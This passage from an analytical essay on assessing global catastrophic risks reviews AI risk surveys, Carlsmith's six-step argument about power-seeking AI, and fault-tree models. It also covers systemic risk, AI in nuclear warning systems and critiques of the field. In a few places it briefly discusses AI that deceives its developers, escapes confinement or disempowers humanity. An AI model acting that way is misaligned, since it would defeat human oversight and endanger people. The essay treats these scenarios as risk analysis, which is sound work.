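One precaution is to publish probabilities without instructions for causing harm. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates, for example, require attack rates and death tolls but no such instructions. Holding a separate biological survey after the 2022 tournament was safer still, but it prevented experts and superforecasters from challenging each other's reasons.

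The mirror-life group took the opposite course and published a long technical report along with its article. This was easier to justify than it would be for most threats, because other scientists had already raised the danger in print and nobody could misuse the information for years, which gave regulators time to respond first. A flaw that someone could exploit next week calls for private warnings to the people who can fix it, with publication afterwards if at all.

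Assessors also need to agree on who decides whether to publish a dangerous finding. Suppose ten teams each discover the same dangerous fact, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe to publish. If they decide separately, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. If publication needs six of the ten to agree, and their mistakes are independent, the chance falls to about 0.015%. In practice the teams would make some of the same mistakes, so a vote would help less than this, but consulting others before publishing is still an easy precaution.

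Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Marani and colleagues released their data and code, so anyone could check the analysis behind their estimates. If a confidential assessment contained an error that doubled a risk, perhaps only its authors would be able to notice. A rival team, like the one Ord and colleagues wanted for collider safety, would help if it had access to the same information.

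## Assessing risks from advanced AI

People who assess pandemics and nuclear war can count past outbreaks and false alarms. No AI system has caused a global catastrophe, so AI has no base rate, and a few years without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk is low. The hazard also changes during the assessment. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the longest software task a model can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long the task takes a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the best result was 1.5 hours when one of the institute's surveys opened on 20 April 2026. Before the survey closed three weeks later, METR had published a result of more than three hours.

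Many of the people who know these systems best also build them. Their interests could bias them either way, since a warning can make a product sound powerful and reassurance can keep regulators away. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of catastrophe from below 0.01% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave 10–25%. The gap is too large to be explained by differing definitions of catastrophe, though some people meant extinction and others meant a permanent loss of human control.

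### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which reached 18,459 people who had published at six leading venues and received replies from 2,778 of them (15%). The invitation was vague about the subject to limit how much worry about AI affected who answered, and most people could claim $50. The researchers looked for signs that respondents held unusual views and found no large effect.

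They assigned each of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to a different random group.

| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

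Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could lead to this outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Yet its median estimate was twice as high, perhaps because a named cause is easier to imagine. The means are two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Quoted figures of 5% and 19.4% may therefore come from the same survey.

Wording had an even larger effect on dates. In the combined forecast, the chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people reached 50% by 2047, but the chance for every *occupation* didn't reach 50% until 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close. Respondents who named the year when the chance for tasks would reach 50% gave answers averaging 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years.

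AI researchers' median estimate of the probability of extremely bad outcomes has barely moved. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives it as 5% in the 2016 survey, and it was 5% again in 2023. Yet between 2022 and 2023, the date by which researchers expected machines to be able to do every task moved 13 years closer. If they had worked out the risk from a detailed picture of the future, they would probably have changed their risk estimates too. Many may instead use 5% to mean "unlikely, but worth worrying about".

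How respondents are recruited can affect survey results more than how questions are worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used a slightly altered version of the first question to survey people who had chosen to attend a talk on extinction at Harvard. Their mean answer was 50.5%. The altered wording and two more years of AI progress may explain part of the difference, but the attendees were not a random sample.

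AI researchers aren't necessarily experts on AI risk either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. In the 2023 survey, respondents who had thought more about the risks tended to give higher estimates. Either the arguments are persuasive, or people who are already worried spend more time thinking about them.

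### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people every month for three years to find out whether they change their minds, something a single survey can't show. The institute recruited more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The 2022 tournament used the same 10% threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

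| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Turning these into one figure requires a probability for each scenario, which can't be derived from the panel's first report. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as closest to reality. If every panellist were certain that a quarter of the panel would choose rapid progress, the forecast would be 25%, even though nobody had given rapid progress a 25% chance of happening. Critics pointed out that the report's wording mixed up the two, and the institute then corrected it, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*.

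The panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert put it at 62% by 2050 and the median superforecaster at 70%. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were far less worried than experts about extinction from AI, but they evidently think AI can do harm, so the two groups may disagree mainly about whether its failures could grow to a global scale.

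### The 2026 Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries to find out which AI risks deserve the most attention over the next five years. The survey covered 24 risks, ranging from toxic content to AI that pursues its own goals, drawn from a catalogue that condenses 74 earlier lists. It ran in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

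Each expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming "business as usual", with no additional safeguards against AI risks, and again assuming that organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 for six of the risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigation |
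|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI acting against human goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition that rushes unsafe systems into use | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Five stayed above 10% with mitigation: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). No risk fell below 5%. The exact order of the top risks is unreliable, because the 95% interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1% to 27.5%. The two scenarios are also hard to compare, because each expert had to imagine what pragmatic mitigation efforts would include.

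The experts agreed more about who is exposed and who should act. They rated AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave most responsibility to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI. Among sectors, they rated information, finance and national security the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues conclude that voluntary action won't be enough, because a developer that slows down for safety suffers the losses itself while everyone else shares the benefit.

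The probabilities need much more caution. Harm counts as catastrophic if it reaches a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or a comparable level in any of eight other areas, including privacy and democratic norms. Experts gave one probability covering all ten areas, so nobody can tell how much of the 21.5% is about deaths. The scale also doesn't require the losses to come from a single event. In 2025, Americans reported to the FBI nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime, and five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion. Only losses caused by AI should count, but an expert could reasonably expect ordinary fraud to reach the "catastrophic" level.

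The scale may also have raised the answers. With five boxes to fill, people may put a few points in the last one to be safe. One of the 24 risks was harm to AI systems themselves, which the scale didn't cover. Experts wrote that they struggled to rate this risk, yet they gave it an average chance of catastrophe of at least 5%. A similar figure for toxic content is therefore weak evidence of danger.

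The LEAP forecasts provide a rough check on the Delphi estimates. The LEAP experts gave a 62% chance that the smaller disaster would happen at all, and a one in four chance that it would come by 2031 if it did. Multiplying these gives about 16%, which is lower than the Delphi panel's figure for dangerous capabilities alone, even though 50 deaths were enough to count as the smaller disaster. The Delphi study counted more kinds of harm and reported means instead of medians, which explains some of the gap.

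The way the survey recruited participants probably explains some of this too. Nearly all of them had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and each rated only the risks they claimed to know. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them completed the survey. The other 109 participants came through professional networks or a public self-nomination form. Someone who volunteers to rate a danger they study for a living is likely to take it seriously. In later rounds, the survey form was also pre-filled with people's earlier answers, which made it easy to leave them unchanged.

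Adding up the risks would exaggerate the total, because they overlap heavily. One AI-designed weapon, for example, could fall under several headings. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the risks all described the same few disasters, the total could be as low as 21.5%, the largest estimate for any single risk. Saeri and colleagues didn't estimate a total and warn against inferring one.

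These estimates can't be compared with estimates of extinction risk. A 21.5% chance of a catastrophe on the Delphi scale is compatible with a 1% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2030, and with a far smaller chance that it kills everyone. The study is more useful for comparing AI risks with one another, because it used the same scale for all of them. Even these comparisons are probably biased towards sudden harms such as cyberattacks, which are easier to picture at a given severity than a gradual loss of jobs.

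### Breaking a catastrophe into steps

Unlike a survey, a pathway model sets out the reasoning behind a number step by step. In 2017 Tony Barrett and Seth Baum published a fault tree for catastrophe from superintelligence, meaning AI that is much more intelligent than humans in all respects. In their model, catastrophe occurs if an AI improves itself to that level and the measures meant to make it safe or contain it fail. They included ways to intervene but didn't estimate the overall probability.

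A system that could deceive its developers about its goals could probably also persuade people to release it from confinement, so checks on its goals and confinement might fail together, as in the laboratory example.

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) maps six kinds of catastrophe from hazard to harm, also without probabilities. Chin points out that some disasters have no simple chain of causes. A tightly connected system can fail even when every part works as intended. Fault trees are poorly suited to such cases because they trace a system's failure to parts that break.

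In a 2021 report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith split the argument into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones had happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build AI that plans, acts on its plans and understands its strategic position | 65% | 65% |
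| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| They end up disempowering almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Critics, including Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, object that long chains bias the answer downwards. People are reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100%. Someone who never goes above 80% can't get more than 26% from six steps, or 11% from ten, however strong the case. If each of the six steps really had a 95% chance, the answer would be 74%. People also forget to update on the earlier steps. By the fifth step they should be imagining a world where AI has already done enormous damage and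 nobody has stopped it. A chain also covers only one route to catastrophe, so the total leaves out the others.

Carlsmith acknowledged that his method could have this bias. But judging a scenario as a whole has its own bias, because people tend to find a detailed story more believable than its separate parts would justify. Splitting the story into steps makes them notice how many things have to go wrong. It also lets two people find the step they disagree about, which participants in the 2022 tournament often failed to do.

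One way to test for bias is to merge some steps and estimate their combined probability directly. The third, fourth and fifth steps together come to 10.4%. Suppose someone accepts those numbers but, when asked directly how likely such systems are to disempower humanity once people have strong reasons to build them, says 25%. Using that answer instead raises the final figure from 5% to about 12%. At least one of the two answers is wrong, and looking for the mistake is likely to teach them more than averaging the two. Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to above 10%.

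### Weighing evidence without probabilities

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. For each risk, it reviews what tests and real incidents have shown, where evidence is missing and where experts disagree. It does not give overall probabilities. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers.

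The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February, says that AI systems show early signs of the abilities needed to escape human control, but not at a level that would let them do so. It also says that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is in future. The report describes an "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful rules, but governments that wait for firm evidence may act too late.

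This approach suits a group whose members could never agree on a number. The report's statements about AI abilities are also easier to check than a forecast for 2100, because another laboratory can repeat a test. But a minister who reads that experts disagree could take the risk to be one in ten or one in a million. RAND's study had the same problem. The report is most useful as evidence for people who make their own estimates, and they should say which findings led them to their number.

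### What recent progress changes

Some of the forecasts behind these judgements are already out of date. The 2023 survey's combined forecast was that AI would be able to solve long-standing mathematical problems in 27 years, such as the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the seven, or help to, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of these experts gave only a 30% chance. Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026) that OpenAI had published an AI solution that month to one of the seven, on the equations of fluid flow.

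A 60% forecast for 2040 would have implied only about a 7% chance of success that early if the chance had been the same every year. Not all forecasters have been too cautious. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group whose median predictions for tests of AI research ability were mostly right. Three quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their accuracy on one year's test scores is only slight evidence that they are right about this risk.

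Superforecasters seem to have changed their views the most. In 2022 they expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did. By spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found that they expected AI to outperform most professionals at desk work by 2047, three years earlier than the experts did. The definitions differ, so the dates aren't strictly comparable, but the order of the two groups has reversed.

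Faster AI progress should raise estimates of catastrophe, but by less than the fivefold gap between LEAP's scenarios. If someone considers only those two scenarios and raises the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 60%, their estimate for 2100 less than doubles, from 3.6% to 6.8%. In Carlsmith's chain, raising the probability of the first step from 65% to 95% raises the result from 5.1% to 7.5%. AI's ability to prove theorems also doesn't show that it can match people at physical work, which LEAP's rapid scenario requires, or that it would seek power.

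Government policy is changing too. On 12 June 2026, two days after LEAP's survey on catastrophic risk closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The Delphi experts had made their final estimates seven months earlier for two scenarios, one in which the world added no safeguards and one in which it made pragmatic efforts across the board. Neither scenario describes 2026 very well, so updating the estimates requires putting new questions to experts as well as redoing the calculations. Even when a survey is done promptly, its results can be slow to reach readers. Grace and colleagues published the journal version of their 2023 results in October 2025, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the 2024 results as "coming soon".

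## Risks that interact, and who counts as an expert

AI specialists usually estimate the risk from AI, and nuclear specialists estimate the risk of nuclear war. Each group could easily leave it to the other to estimate the risk that AI helps to start a nuclear war. Some critics say that assessing hazards one by one hides the ways they combine. Others object that a small group with unusual values may be deciding which dangers count.

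### How small risks combine

Hazards can share a cause, trigger one another or strike the same weak point. Suppose two catastrophes each have a 1% chance of happening in the next decade. If they are independent, the chance of both is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. But if the first raises the chance of the second to 30%, the chance of both is 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.3%, which is thirty times as high. The second still has a 1% chance overall if its chance is about 0.7% when the first doesn't happen.

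A shared cause has a similar effect. Suppose a war between great powers has a 10% chance, and each catastrophe has a 10% chance during such a war and no chance otherwise. Each still has a 1% chance overall, but the chance of both is now 0.1%.

Two catastrophes may also do more harm together than they would separately. In the table, each alone kills 100 million people, but both together kill 2 billion because no region can help another.

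| | Independent | First raises the chance of the second to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of exactly one | 1.98% | 1.4% |
| Chance of both | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| Expected deaths | 2.2 million | 7.4 million |

The link between the two hazards slightly lowers the chance that any catastrophe happens but more than triples the expected deaths. Assessing the hazards separately would give 1% for each, with or without the link.

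### Vulnerability, exposure and systemic risk

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, criticised the field for concentrating on single events that could wipe out humanity directly. They adapted a formula from disaster research:

risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external danger, vulnerability is a weakness that lets it do harm, and exposure is the extent to which the two meet. An earthquake threatens a town only if the town lies in an earthquake zone and has buildings that can collapse. Nobody has a scale for the vulnerability of civilisation, so the formula is more a way of thinking than a calculation. It shows that governments can reduce a risk even when they cannot prevent the hazard. Nobody can stop a supereruption, for example, but stored food would save lives after one.

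Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by their origin.

| Origin | Example |
|---|---|
| Human existence | People need a steady supply of food, water and air |
| Omission | Nobody has built a warning system for supervolcanoes |
| Negligence | The world depends on a few staple crops |
| Intention | Intelligence agencies leave known flaws in infrastructure software |

They accept that vulnerability hardly matters for a few extreme hazards, such as a physics experiment that changed the laws of nature near the Earth. But they point out that many past civilisations declined slowly, and that even a small shock could bring down a fragile one. They call such collapses "boring apocalypses" in their title.

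Systemic risk arises from the links between parts of a system. *Global systemic risk*, a research page from Cambridge's CSER, describes how local shocks can cascade and slow stresses can wear down the world's resilience. In March 2021, for instance, a single container ship blocked the Suez Canal and cost billions of dollars in lost trade.

Links also protect people, which makes their overall effect hard to judge. In a thought experiment by Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, someone ties together 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Each ladder is now much less likely to fall, but if one does, they all do. Similarly, food imports can get a country through a bad harvest, but not if its main suppliers all ban exports at once.

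*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, 2025) adds the idea of latent risk, which stays dormant until conditions change. If industrial society collapsed, for example, survivors might struggle to rebuild it because earlier generations had used up the most accessible fossil fuels. An assessment that counts only immediate deaths would miss this risk.

### Why systemic accounts are hard to use

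The main objection to systemic accounts is that they seldom produce probabilities or clear priorities. Oliver, Doherty and colleagues (2025), in *Appraising cascading systemic risks, ‘watchpoints’, and interventions*, tried the approach on air quality, infectious disease and food security in Britain. Their 36 experts drew 39 "risk cascades", chains of events that end in harm to health, and the project listed 681 ways to monitor or interrupt them, which is too many for a minister to act on.

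Oliver and colleagues consider these risks too complex for the usual probability estimates. But they couldn't study all 39 cascades in depth, so they went back to the kind of scoring used in a risk matrix. They had the experts score each cascade for likelihood and impact, and kept four for each subject. They acknowledge that their method largely left out risks that compound one another.

The exercise found that, of 49 measures against infectious disease, 34 would also improve food security and nine would improve air quality. Few measures clearly made another problem worse, though many effects depended on circumstances. Three separate assessments would probably have missed these interactions. A government can use such findings to choose between measures even without knowing how probable each risk is.

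Researchers can also quantify interactions one pair at a time. The 2024 nuclear panel did this when it estimated how much a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would raise the risk of nuclear catastrophe. But the 15 issues in the *One Earth* scan would require 15 × 14 = 210 such questions, and more if assessors also considered three issues at once. They would have to choose the pairs that seem most dangerous, and AI in nuclear weapons systems, which the scan ranked first, is an obvious candidate.

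### AI in nuclear command and warning

AI would enter a system that already has serious weaknesses. The United States has a policy of launching nuclear missiles on warning of an attack, before any incoming missile has landed. Liu and colleagues call this an intended vulnerability because the government accepts some risk of accidental war in return for readiness and stronger deterrence.

AI could help by explaining false alarms sooner. In Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's 2013 model of accidental war, an alarm has a 13.5% chance of going unexplained if checks take two minutes on average and leaders have four minutes to decide. If AI cut the average check to one minute, the chance would fall to *e*⁻⁴, or 1.8%. But if AI also sped up attacks, so that leaders had only two minutes, the chance would return to 13.5%, cancelling the benefit of faster checks.

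AI could also make separate checks fail together. Suppose satellites and radar each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly confirming an attack. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong one time in a million. But if the same AI software interprets both, and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fault that makes both wrong, the chance of a false confirmation rises to about 11 in a million. Requiring a human to make the final decision wouldn't remove this danger, because that person would still see two sensors that seemed to agree.

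AI could also increase the risk of nuclear war without being part of the command system. Liu and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could reveal the location of nuclear forces that a country thought were safe. In a crisis, a government that feared losing its weapons would have a reason to use them early. More accurate AI could make this danger worse, although better surveillance might also reassure a government that nobody was preparing to attack.

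The evidence on AI's overall effect on the risk of nuclear war is weak. The 2013 model contains no data on AI. The 2024 panel's estimates imply that limits on high-risk AI in nuclear command would lower the chance of nuclear catastrophe by 2045 by about 1 percentage point on the experts' figures and 0.07 points on the superforecasters'. The question covered only high-risk uses, so the answers don't show whether AI as a whole makes nuclear war more likely. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to test the real systems.

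Considering vulnerability suggests a remedy that doesn't depend on settling this question. If governments gave leaders more time to decide, they would reduce the danger from faulty AI, broken radar and hackers, but they might also weaken deterrence. Liu and colleagues quote the theorist Kenneth Boulding, who argued that nuclear weapons with no chance of going off would deter nobody.

### The democratic critique

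In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that the field's most influential work depends on values that few people share. They call this the "techno-utopian approach" and identify three beliefs behind it: that people should use technology to move beyond their biological limits; that the best future is the one with the greatest total well-being, which favours a very large population; and that effects on the distant future should often decide what people do now.

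These values affect what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity". By that definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction. Cremer and Kemp suspect that many people would disagree, but they acknowledge there has been little research on what the public wants from the far future.

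Values also affect which remedies researchers recommend. Cremer and Kemp point out that Ord's *The Precipice* treats AI as the greatest risk but recommends safety research instead of a delay or halt. A halt would be a huge loss to someone who thinks humanity's potential depends on advanced technology, but someone without that belief might see it as the obvious precaution.

They also worry that governments could use fear of extinction to justify surveillance and emergency powers. They cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where governments used more emergency provisions, after allowing for the severity of the disaster. This is only a correlation, but it is a good reason to assess the dangers of a remedy as well as those of the hazard.

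The critique is much stronger against broad definitions of existential risk than against forecasts of deaths. A forecaster doesn't need to hold any of the three beliefs to estimate the chance that a tenth of humanity will die. Cremer and Kemp think that people with very different values can agree that extinction is bad, and they want researchers to study the probability of a catastrophe separately from its ethics. But values matter when someone chooses a threshold, decides how much future people count or draws up the list of hazards.

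### Who writes the research

The review by Jehn and colleagues offers some evidence on how narrow the field is. Their July 2024 search of OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, found 3,437 documents. They grouped these by shared references, giving less weight to sources that many documents cited. Removing irrelevant groups, including some about illness in individual patients, left 1,105 documents in ten clusters.

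Authors in the United States and Britain contribute around 60% of the field's publications. About 75% of authors are men, and none of the ten most prolific is a woman. The gender figures are approximate because software guessed each author's gender from their first name. Men make up about 85% of authors in the cluster on food security and resilience, but the pandemic and biotechnology clusters are closer to an even split.

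Seth Baum and David Denkenberger have published the most. But a small group of authors dominates only the food security cluster and the cluster containing the field's foundational texts. About a quarter of each year's publications focus on AI, while ecosystem collapse gets surprisingly little attention. The AI and climate clusters overlap most with the foundational texts, perhaps because researchers on different hazards cite the same definitions.

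The search used English phrases, so it would have missed much of the work in other languages and probably overstates the American and British share. It also missed research posted only on internet forums, where much of the technical work on AI safety appears. Kemp co-wrote both this review and the democratic critique, so the review isn't fully independent support for his argument. The team did publish its data and code for others to check.

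To show that the authors' conclusions are wrong, a critic needs evidence that a broader group would have judged the risks better, not just an accurate count of authors.

### Whether wider panels judge better

Cremer and Kemp give three reasons for involving more people: everyone would bear the consequences, diverse groups reason better, and voters can restrain extreme policies. The second reason, unlike the first, depends on whether the public is good at forecasting, and a defender of specialists could reply that most citizens can't judge whether mirror bacteria would evade the immune system.

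The theoretical case for diversity comes from Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed in models that a varied group can outperform a group of individually better problem-solvers. A simple formula for averaged estimates shows how this can happen:

(group's error)² = average of members' squared errors − variance of their estimates

Diversity among experts makes their average estimate more accurate only when their errors cancel out. Suppose the true probability of an event is 10%. Three specialists with similar training say 12%, 13% and 14%, so their average is 3 points too high. Three people with different backgrounds say 2%, 8% and 17%. Their individual errors are larger on average, but their average estimate of 9% is only 1 point too low. If they had said 14%, 20% and 32%, all their errors would have been in the same direction, and their average would have been 12 points too high.

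Evidence from real panels is much scarcer. Cremer and Kemp cite citizens' assemblies that recommended far-reaching climate policies. These show that ordinary people can work through a difficult subject and agree on proposals, but not that they would estimate probabilities more accurately than specialists. Oliver and colleagues chose a varied group of experts but didn't compare it with a narrower panel. Their participants were keen to discuss current problems such as labour shortages, and paid less attention to cyberattacks involving AI.

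In the 2022 forecasting tournament, both experts and superforecasters easily beat a sample of the educated public. This is a good reason not to replace specialists with an opinion poll, although a poll is very different from an assembly that hears evidence and deliberates. The mirror-life warning is the best example in favour of breadth, because it took several disciplines to see the danger. But it supports mixing specialists more than asking the public, because the people involved were all scientists with relevant knowledge.

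A reasonable compromise is to have specialists from several fields estimate the probabilities and let citizens decide which harms matter most, as in deliberative ranking. Cremer and Kemp would also have citizens approve policy recommendations. The specialists' estimates could be weighted by how well each specialist answers test questions. To test whether diversity improves the estimates, organisers could give a narrow panel and a mixed one the same questions about outbreaks, conflicts and AI progress over the next two years, then compare their scores.
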